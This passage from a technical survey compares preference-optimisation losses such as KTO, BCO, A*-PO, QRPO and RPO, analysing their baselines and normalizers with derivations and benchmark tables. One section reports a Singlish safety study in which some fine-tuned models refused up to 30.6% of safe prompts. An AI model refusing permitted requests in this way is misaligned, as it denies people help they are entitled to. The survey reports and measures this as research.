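Here m is the number of records, and the last prompt is paired with the first response. If x₁ asks for a cover letter and y₂ is a soup recipe, the pair's log-ratio measures how much training has changed the probability of answering that request with the recipe. The matched responses would be a worse sample because they are often deliberately good or bad examples with unusually large log-ratios. All the records in the batch share the same estimate, which the paper acknowledges is biased.

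Training treats z₀ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this for stability and say that z₀ exists only to control when the loss saturates. It therefore can't change the direction of an update. A thumbs-up always pushes the log-probability of its response up and a thumbs-down always pushes it down, with a weight of

λτ σ(τ(ℓ − z₀)) [1 − σ(τ(ℓ − z₀))],

where λ is λ_D or λ_U. The weight is largest at ℓ = z₀ and shrinks on both sides. In DRO, by contrast, a thumbs-up pushes the response down once its log-ratio has passed the target.

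The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The paper recommends that the total weight on thumbs-up be 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on thumbs-down. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, more weight on the thumbs-down responses may work better.

### The BCO loss and its link to DPO

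Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from DPO. Let a and b be τ times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. The DPO loss is −log σ(a − b). BCO instead trains the policy as a classifier that predicts each label separately, with the loss −log σ(a) − log σ(−b). Multiplying out the two probabilities gives

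σ(a) σ(−b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b),

whereas σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b−a)). The extra terms e^(−a) and e^b make the classifier's loss larger than the DPO loss, so it is an upper bound.

Subtracting the same number δ from a and b leaves the DPO loss unchanged but turns the extra terms into e^(δ−a) and e^(b−δ). Their product does not depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (a + b)/2.

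This δ is specific to one pair. At the optimal policy, a and b are the two rewards minus V*(x), so the best δ is the average of the two rewards, minus V*(x), and it changes from prompt to prompt. With isolated ratings, either a or b is missing. Jung and colleagues therefore average a over all thumbs-up responses and b over all thumbs-down responses, use the midpoint of the two averages as δ, and smooth it with a running average. Their derivation supports a shift that depends on the prompt, but BCO uses one shift for the whole dataset.

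The bound can also be loose. For the middle prompt from earlier, with a = 0.380 and b = −0.620, the DPO loss is 0.313, while the classifier's loss is 0.948 even with the best δ. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that lowering an upper bound does not necessarily lower the DPO loss.

### A model of thumbs with an intercept

BCO also has a more direct justification as logistic regression. Suppose that a user approves of a response with probability σ(r(x,y)), so that r is the log-odds of approval. Substituting the prompt-level equation for r gives

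P(thumbs-up) = σ(τℓ + V*(x)),

where ℓ is the log-ratio under the optimal policy. V*(x) is now the intercept, the log-odds of approval for a response whose probability should stay the same. It is the soft value of the log-odds instead of the 0/1 rating, so it can be negative. In this model a user's lenience can be a pure shift, which V* absorbs, even though nobody can give a thumbs-up worth 1.3.

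BCO uses this model with V(x) = −δ for every prompt. The corresponding intercept in KTO is −τz₀, which is the same for every prompt in a batch. Because z₀ cannot be negative, this intercept cannot be positive, even if users approve of most responses.

Estimating z₀ more accurately wouldn't solve the problem. Even the exact value for each prompt starts at zero, whatever the approval rate. Under the optimal policy, it is 0.073, 0.111 and 0.026 for the hard, middle and easy prompts from the first table, while V* is 0.159, 0.620 and 0.935.

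KTO also departs from the logistic model in the shape of its loss. Suppose a share q of users approves of a response, and write s for σ(τ(ℓ − z₀)). With equal weights, the expected KTO loss is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = q + (1 − 2q)s.

KTO's expected loss is linear in s, so it is lowest at s = 1 if q is above one half and at s = 0 if q is below. KTO therefore learns the majority rating. BCO's logistic loss is lowest at s = q, so BCO fits the approval rate.

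Changing the KTO weights moves the threshold from one half to λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). If the weights exactly balance the two labels, the threshold equals the approval rate of the whole dataset. KTO then pushes a response that 12% of users like up if the overall rate is 9% and down if the rate is 50%, regardless of how well other responses to the same prompt did.

### What a constant does to easy and hard prompts

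For 0/1 ratings, the easy and hard prompts have soft values of 0.935 and 0.159, which average 0.547. With that constant as the baseline, every thumbs-up counts for +0.453 and every thumbs-down for −0.547 on both prompts. A thumbs-up should count for only +0.065 on the easy prompt and for +0.841 on the hard one. Under DRO's squared loss, a constant like this makes the policy overshoot on the hard prompt but does little harm on the easy one, as in the earlier example with V = 0.571.

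KTO and BCO have different losses, so they need a separate example. It has a high-approval prompt and a low-approval prompt, each with a better and a worse response that are equally likely under the reference policy and in the data. The log-odds of approval are 3 and 2 on the high-approval prompt and −2 and −3 on the low-approval one. Because the log-odds differ by 1 on both prompts, the optimal policy at τ = 1 gives the better response a probability of 0.731 on each. The table shows the policies that minimise each loss when training starts from the reference policy.

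| | Generous prompt | Stingy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the better and worse response | 95% and 88% | 12% and 5% |
| Correct intercept V* | 2.62 | −2.38 |
| Better response, logistic loss with correct V* | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Better response, logistic loss with no shift | 0.527 | 0.964 |
| Better response, BCO | 0.538 | 0.985 |
| Better response, KTO with z₀ = 0 | 0.543 | 1.000 |

On the generous prompt, both responses receive mostly thumbs-up, so a constant baseline pushes both up. Their probabilities can't both rise, and the policy ends up close to a copy of the data. On the stingy prompt, the baseline pushes both responses down, and the worse one loses almost all its probability. BCO's shift settles at about −0.70 if the two prompts are equally common. It moves the intercept in the same direction for both prompts, which slightly improves the result on one and worsens it on the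 other.

Real training would be less extreme because it stops early and the prompts share parameters. But approval does vary by topic and user. For example, hearts cluster in emotional conversations with Meta's chatbot. With a constant baseline, training on such logs would tend to push the model toward the logged answers in emotional conversations and away from them on factual questions, even if the answers were equally good for their prompts. A simple remedy would be to use a separate shift for each topic or group of users, though this wouldn't correct for differences within a group.

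A constant reference point does little harm when approval rates are similar across prompts. It also does less harm when the responses come from the current policy, because a baseline then has little effect on the average update.

The problem also largely disappears when each prompt has one good and one bad response, and most tests of these methods use such data. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their binary labels by splitting preference pairs, so every prompt had an approval rate of exactly one half. In another test, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the good responses, and their method still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But random discarding lowers the approval rate by about the same amount for every kind of prompt, so this tests an overall imbalance, which the weights can correct, and not the variation between prompts that a value network is meant to capture.

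### The evidence for KTO

KTO's saturating loss offers some protection against wrong labels. Suppose a response with a thumbs-up has τ(ℓ − z₀) = −4. Leaving out the common factor of τ, its weight is 0.018 under KTO and 0.982 under a logistic loss. A mistaken label therefore has little effect on training, but so does a correct label on a good response that is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower τ and more passes through the data.

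The paper's ablations on a Mistral-based 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback favour the saturating loss. The scores below are accuracies on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses.

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
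| With a logistic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

Removing z₀ had a much smaller effect than changing the loss, so KTO's advantage on these data seems to depend more on how it weights individual records than on its reference point.

KTO has also been tested on larger models than DRO-V, which beat KTO on models of at most 3 billion parameters. Without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion. KTO had no significant advantage over DPO on Pythia models. In a human evaluation of Mistral 7B, raters preferred KTO's output to the dataset's reference answers in 72.9% of comparisons, compared with 62.1% for DPO's output.

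*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts KTO to image generators and averages the KL term over all the prompts in the dataset. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### BCO against KTO

Jung and colleagues found that the logistic loss works better than KTO once it has a suitable shift. Their main test used HelpSteer2, a dataset with two responses per prompt and helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. They counted the top score as a thumbs-up and all others as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four base models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. The next table shows results for two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with AlpacaEval scores corrected for response length.

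| Method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO scored higher than KTO in every column, but the Arena-Hard margins of error are about 2 points. None of these three methods improved on the starting Qwen model on AlpacaEval.

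The comparison may be unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues used learning rates of at most 0.0000005, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for models of about 8 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues also report setting λ_U, the weight on thumbs-down, to 1.58 to correct for the surplus of thumbs-down in HelpSteer2, but this makes the imbalance worse. If the experiments used this setting, thumbs-down had about 2.5 times the total weight of thumbs-up.

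In diagnosing KTO, the paper focuses on the rule that z₀ can't be negative. Under the reference policy, the average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which falls below zero as the policy moves away from the reference. Unlike z₀, BCO's δ can follow this average below zero. In one training run, z₀ fell to zero early and stayed there. KTO and the unshifted logistic loss stayed closer to the reference model than BCO did.

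A z₀ of zero isn't necessarily a fault, because Jung and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect z₀ to approach zero after such fine-tuning, and recommend setting it to zero to save computation. The unshifted logistic loss is better evidence that the shift matters, since it performed worse than BCO at the same learning rate.

HelpSteer2 has limited variation between prompts. Jung and colleagues excluded pairs with equal scores, so no prompt could have two thumbs-up. Based on the reported totals, about 77% of prompts had one of each label and 23% had two thumbs-down. The labels also came from annotation scores, and Jung and colleagues name the lack of benchmarks with real binary feedback as their main limitation.

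### Instability in a Singlish safety study

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo et al., 2025) used KTO to make an 8-billion-parameter model safer in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Approval rates in the training data differed greatly between prompts, because each unsafe prompt had a good response (a refusal) and a bad one, while each safe prompt had only a good response.

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
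|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then DPO on unsafe prompts | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO on all prompts | 8.7% | 1.0% |

Adding the safe prompts nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals. A constant baseline may have helped here, because every thumbs-up on a safe prompt kept raising the probability of a helpful answer. A value network could have learned that safe prompts always earn approval. If all the helpful answers then lost the same amount of log-probability, the network could have raised V to match, leaving no error to correct the drop.

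KTO was less stable without supervised fine-tuning first. The KL divergence spiked, and the log-ratios on unsafe examples behaved erratically. Lim and colleagues suspect that z₀ causes the loss to saturate in the wrong places. In their example, two responses both have a log-ratio of 10, but z₀ is 5 for the first and 10 for the second. At τ = 1, the second response gets about 38 times as much weight, even though the policy has moved further from the reference in the second case.

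Their modified loss, KTO-S, adds z₀ to positive log-ratios and subtracts it from negative ones. The size of each update then depends on |ℓ| + z₀, so a larger z₀ always makes the update smaller, and z₀ no longer acts as a baseline. KTO-S had smaller KL fluctuations and its loss converged faster. These results fit the team's explanation but don't prove it. The safety results hardly changed. After supervised fine-tuning, toxic replies fell from 8.7% to 8.5%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.0% to 4.1%.

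### Offline and online KTO

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) compared offline KTO, which trains on existing responses, with an online version that generates new ones during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a reward model to provide the ratings. For KTO, DPO and GRPO, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions.

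The single reference point is unlikely to be the main reason for this gap, since DPO has the same gap even though its normalizer cancels. *Humanline* closed the gap without generating new responses. It regularly updated the reference model to match the policy from the previous step and limited each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. Updating the reference accounted for most of the improvement, but with a moving reference, ℓ no longer measures the total distance from the original model, and V* changes during training.

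The result depends on the data, since performance was significantly worse when the team trained on the quarter of responses with the lowest probability under the starting model. Logs from a recent version of the same model might avoid this problem, but *Humanline* does not test the method on ratings from users.

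## Computing the normalizer instead of learning it

A baseline can vary by prompt without a value network. Researchers have estimated the soft value from sampled responses, replaced it with the mean reward, transformed the reward so that its normalizer is a known constant, and normalized over the responses in the log. All of these methods avoid training a second large model, but most need ratings for responses that no user saw.

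### Sampling from the reference policy

Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r/τ), so anyone who can run the reference model and rate its output can estimate it. Brantley and colleagues do this in their method, A*-PO. For each training prompt they draw N responses from π_ref and compute

V̂(x) = τ log [(1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/τ)].

They need to do this only once, before training, because V* doesn't depend on the current policy. The policy then generates one new response per prompt at each step, and training minimises (r − V̂ − τℓ)², where ℓ is the log-ratio. This is the DRO loss with a precomputed V̂ in place of the value network.

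V̂ is too low on average, even though the average inside the logarithm is unbiased. Because the logarithm is concave, underestimating that average lowers V̂ by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The error can be large at low temperatures. For example, the hard prompt from earlier, with an approval rate of 0.1, has a soft value of 0.770 at τ = 0.1, and eight samples give the following estimates.

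| Approved responses among eight | Probability | V̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 38.3% | 0.792 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 0.861 |
| 3 or more | 3.8% | 0.902 or higher |

The average estimate is 0.466. V̂ is zero in 43% of cases and slightly too high in the rest. It would take 44 samples to bring the chance of seeing no approved response below 1%. Raising the temperature helps without requiring more samples. At τ = 1/2, the soft value is 0.247 and the average estimate from eight samples is 0.207.

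Brantley and colleagues prove that the average reward of the policies produced during training approaches that of π*. They assume that the model can represent π*, that log-ratios are bounded, and that the reference policy solves every problem with probability at least v > 0. The method does not need to deliberately explore unlikely responses. The part of the error bound that comes from estimating V* shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. It also grows with the smaller of exp(1/τ) − 1 and 1/v. For the hard prompt at τ = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 10, so the reference policy's success rate determines this factor.

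The experiments depart from this theory by using τ = 1/2 to estimate V* but τ = 0.001 in the policy loss. At τ = 0.001, the hard prompt's soft value is 0.998, but the number A*-PO subtracts is about a quarter of that. The mismatch does little harm with fresh responses, but it would bias a policy trained on logged ratings.

On mathematics problems, A*-PO was about as accurate as its competitors and considerably faster. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH, with accuracy averaged over four benchmarks. REBEL fits the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the normalizer cancels.

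| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory | KL from the reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 38.9 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 0.133 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 49.1 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 0.124 | 50.2 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 50.3 |

The time for A*-PO includes the initial sampling. GRPO compared only two responses per prompt, far fewer than usual, which makes it faster but gives it a noisy baseline. On the 3-billion-parameter model, REBEL was slightly more accurate than A*-PO. In a test with long reasoning chains on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, and their average accuracies were all within one point.

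In the ablations, the quality of the estimate mattered even with fresh responses. As N rose from 1 to 32, training rewards rose almost steadily, while accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at N = 8. Results also improved as the temperature used for the estimate fell from infinity, where V̂ is just the mean reward, towards 1/8. One possible reason is that the reference policy's mean reward soon becomes too low a baseline for an improving policy.

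Brantley and colleagues also tried dropping every problem on which all N samples failed, which are the problems where V̂ is zero. With N = 8, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy of any setting they tried. The filter is crude, because with eight samples it would discard 43% of problems that the reference model solves one time in ten.

### Subtracting the mean reward

Subtracting the mean reward is simpler still. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, attribute this shortcut to the team behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models and work out what it optimises. The method, called policy mirror descent, uses the model at the start of each round, π_t, as that round's reference policy. The policy generates several responses per prompt, and training minimises the squared difference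 between τℓ and the reward minus its mean r̄ under π_t.

The approximation is good at high temperatures, where V* is close to the mean, but poor at the low temperatures people use for reasoning. For the hard prompt at τ = 0.1, it gives 0.1 instead of 0.770.

This is a case of the fixed underestimate analysed earlier, with μ and π_ref both equal to π_t. Xu and colleagues solve for the resulting policy with the Lambert function W, the inverse of w·exp(w):

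π(y) = π_t(y) exp(Δ/τ − W[(k/τ) exp(Δ/τ)]), with Δ = r(y) − r̄.

They show that this policy maximises the KL-regularised objective minus (k/2) χ²(π ‖ π_t), the chi-squared penalty derived earlier for an underestimated V. Here k, which the paper writes as λ/τ, is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate p, k approaches p(1 − p) as τ goes to zero, so the chi-squared penalty remains in that limit while the KL penalty vanishes.

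The penalty slows progress mainly on hard prompts. At τ = 0.1, one round of training to convergence would raise the hard prompt's approval rate from 0.1 to 0.9996 with the correct V*, but only to 0.746 with the mean reward. For a prompt with an approval rate of 0.5, the mean reward gives 0.997, so the shortcut makes almost no difference there. Repeated rounds can make up the shortfall, but training on a fixed log has only one round.

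In exchange, using the mean reward makes the target far less sensitive to sampling error. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the hard prompt, and the baseline for each comes from the other seven. The correct V* gives a target log-ratio of −7.70 for a rejected response. If V* is estimated from the other seven responses, the target is 0 when none of them succeeded and −8.05 when one did. With the mean reward, the two targets are 0 and −1.43. Xu and colleagues conclude that the log-partition function becomes usable only once the number of responses exceeds roughly 1/p, which is hard to achieve early in training.

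They trained two Qwen models on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt and made 16 updates from each large batch, so most updates used slightly outdated responses. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that reweights and clips whole responses instead of individual tokens.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
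| Policy gradient on fresh responses | 18.5 | – |
| Mean reward, lowest score over τ | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Mean reward, highest score over τ | 19.6 | 44.0 |

The gain over GRPO is large, but a plain policy gradient with fresh responses also beat GRPO by almost five points on the smaller model. Much of the gain may therefore come from GRPO's poor performance with outdated responses. The mean-reward method was about as accurate as that policy gradient and roughly 4.5 times faster per token. Scores on the smaller model were 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6 as τ rose from 0.005 to 0.02, which suggests differences of two points are within the noise.

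Xu and colleagues also trained with the sampled log-partition function, but those runs were highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger τ. A*-PO's success with a sampled estimate doesn't contradict this, because A*-PO computed the estimate at a temperature of 1/2 and trained on fresh responses.

### Changing the reward so that Z is known

Sampling works tolerably for 0/1 rewards because no single response can dominate the average. It can fail completely for reward models, whose scores have no fixed upper limit. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, at τ = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10^40 samples, because extremely rare responses account for nearly all of the average.

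Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) replaces the reward with a rank. Let q(x,y) be the probability that a new response from π_ref has a reward no higher than r(x,y). A response that matches or beats 80% of the reference policy's responses has q = 0.8.

If rewards are continuous, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. To see this, take any number u between 0 and 1 and find the reward that a fraction u of the reference policy's responses do not exceed. A response has q ≤ u exactly when its reward is at or below that level, which happens with probability u. The partition function is then

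Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/τ) du = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1)

for every prompt. The soft value τ log Z is 0.541 at τ = 1 and 0.770 at τ = 0.1. (It matches the hard prompt's soft value only because that prompt's approval rate happens to equal τ.) At τ = 0.1, therefore, only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses should become more likely.

The printed loss drops the −1 and uses 1 + τ log τ as the soft value. This is harmless at the temperatures Matrenok and colleagues recommend, 0.1 and below, but at τ = 1 it gives 1 instead of 0.541. The exact formula is just as easy to compute.

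QRPO still requires sampling, because q depends on the reference policy's rewards. Matrenok and colleagues generated between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt and estimated q as the fraction whose reward was no higher than the training response's. The error in this estimate averages zero and enters the squared loss like noise in a rating, so with enough prompts it doesn't move the minimum. In A*-PO, the sampling error is inside a logarithm, where it causes bias. Even one reference response can be enough for QRPO. The estimate of q is then 1 if the training response's reward is at least as high as the reference response's, and 0 otherwise.

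### What the ranks leave out

A rank does not measure how much better one response is than another. Suppose the scores for one prompt range from 1 to 10 and those for another from 4.9 to 5.1. QRPO treats the two prompts alike, although the choice of response hardly matters for the second. But ranks remove differences in scale between prompts as well as the shifts that V* absorbs.

Ranks also can't distinguish between responses that beat everything the reference policy writes, since q is 1 for all of them. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training. They also show that q can be replaced by any increasing function f(q), which has the normalizer ∫₀¹ exp(f(u)/τ) du, provided that the integral is finite. With f(q) = log q, the optimal policy gives the same distribution of rewards as picking the best of 1/τ + 1 samples from the reference policy. In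 preliminary experiments, this version did slightly worse than plain q.

Thumbs are a harder case because they produce ties. If the reference policy earns approval at a rate p, a thumbs-up has q = 1 and every thumbs-down has q = 1 − p. Two things then go wrong. The gap between the ratings becomes p instead of 1, so an approved response to a hard prompt counts for less when it should count for more. The distribution is also no longer uniform, and Z becomes

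(1 − p) exp((1 − p)/τ) + p exp(1/τ),

which again depends on the prompt. Using the constant anyway would make rejected responses more likely on hard prompts. At p = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, a thumbs-down has q = 0.9, which is above the supposed soft value of 0.770.

Breaking ties at random would make q uniform again, but the policy can't predict the random part, and the squared loss averages it out. The appropriate normalizer is then the smaller one for the average rank. For the same prompt, the soft value of the average rank is 0.726, so the constant would be an overestimate. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version of QRPO for rewards with few possible values, in which Z must again be estimated.

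### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method, varying the data, the temperature and the learning rate. The answers in the Magpie-Air dataset come from a stronger model than either starting model. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

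| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO was clearly ahead only with Llama on UltraFeedback. Its win rate there without the length correction was 65.6%, so the model probably wrote long answers. This fits poorly with the paper's finding that training directly on ArmoRM's scores reduces length bias. The paper illustrates that finding mainly with the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air.

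For code, the reward was the share of tests a LeetCode solution passed. QRPO raised the average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues treat this reward as continuous, although many solutions probably tie by passing every test or none.

The benchmark scores are weak evidence about the normalizer itself. The best chat results came at τ = 0.0003, where the soft value is 0.998. With three reference responses, the number used for UltraFeedback, q can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A response that beats all three would start with an error of +0.002, and any other response with −0.33 or lower. Training at that temperature mostly makes responses less likely and depends on the model's generalisation to move the lost probability to better ones. In the experiments, models trained at low temperatures improved quickly and then deteriorated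 sharply.

The evidence that the constant works as intended is better at τ = 0.1. The better responses in a preference dataset had an average q of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45, on either side of the predicted threshold of 0.77. During training, the better responses became more likely than under the reference policy and the worse ones less likely.

Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparisons because it trains two networks and has no public implementation. They left out KTO because it had performed worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier work.

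### Normalising over the responses in the log

Reward partitioning optimization (RPO), the alternative to DRO described earlier, uses only existing ratings. It computes its estimate V̂(x) with the formula for the soft value, but sums over only the logged responses to the prompt. The estimate would be correct if the log contained every possible response. When the log contains only a few, the sum omits nearly all of Z, and V̂ is far too low.

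The error is very large for long responses. Suppose a prompt has two logged responses, a rejected one with a log-probability of −280 under the reference policy and an approved one with −320. At τ = 1, V̂ is −280, while V* lies between 0 and 1. Both responses start with a large positive error, 280 for the rejected one and 281 for the approved one, so training makes both more likely with almost equal force. The loss reaches zero only when the policy assigns all its probability to the logged responses. This example assumes that an implementation sums log-probabilities over tokens, as the formula implies.

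RPO therefore comes close to imitating the logged responses even when there are several per prompt, and with only one, the rating drops out altogether. In an ablation by the RPO team, setting V̂ to zero made results much worse, and judges preferred the full method in more than 90% of comparisons. The team credits normalisation, but the result is also consistent with the imitation account, because setting V̂ to zero removes most of the incentive to imitate them.

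If the responses in a log came from the reference policy, averaging exp(r/τ) over the other responses to the same prompt, without multiplying by π_ref, gives a sound estimate of Z. If they came from a different policy μ, each term needs the weight π_ref/μ, and μ is often unknown for user logs. GFlowRL also averages within a group, but its responses come from the policy being trained.

RPO's reported win rates are nevertheless high. Against KTO, it won 83% to 94% of comparisons with Mistral as the judge and 61% to 72% with LLaMA. Its win rates against the starting model and DRO were similar to these, so the results are weak evidence about which baseline is better. The latest version of the paper extends the tests to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In those tests, raising the standard deviation of the noise added to the ratings from 0.1 to 1 lowered RPO's win rate over supervised fine-tuning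 by only about 6 to 7 points, with GPT-4o as the judge. The team interprets this as robustness, but a method that mostly imitates its data would show the same pattern.

### When the only ratings are in the log

A*-PO and QRPO need ratings of new responses sampled from the reference model, so neither can run on logged thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. A classifier trained on those ratings could supply the missing ones, much as Meta's team used one to predict hearts. Its scores would be continuous, which would also solve QRPO's problem with ties. But the policy would then learn the classifier's mistakes, including those on responses unlike any in the log.

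If the logged responses came from the reference policy, an ordinary classifier can still estimate the mean reward by predicting the approval rate p(x) from the prompt. The classifier is also a learned network, but it has a fixed target and needs training only once, before the policy. Cross-fitting, which is awkward for DRO, becomes straightforward.

For thumbs, p also limits how far V* can be from the mean. Users may disagree about a response, so let its rating be the share of them who would approve. The soft value is lowest, at p, when all responses have the same share. It is highest when users are unanimous about each response, which gives the formula used throughout for 0/1 ratings:

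p ≤ V* ≤ τ log(1 − p + p exp(1/τ)).

| Approval rate p | Range of V* at τ = 1 | Range of V* at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 to 0.159 | 0.100 to 0.770 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 to 0.620 | 0.500 to 0.931 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 to 0.935 | 0.900 to 0.989 |

At τ = 1, the mean reward underestimates the true soft value by at most about 0.12, so a plain approval predictor is nearly as good a baseline. At τ = 0.1, the approval rate alone doesn't determine the baseline. Using the upper limit there would be risky, because much of the variation in thumbs ratings comes from differences between users, and overestimates do more damage than underestimates.

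These limits don't hold if a different model wrote the logged responses. Suppose users approved 90% of a stronger model's answers to a prompt but would approve only 10% of the reference policy's. At τ = 1, V* is at most 0.159, but a classifier trained on the log would predict 0.9. The papers on these four methods don't test this kind of approval predictor on logged thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
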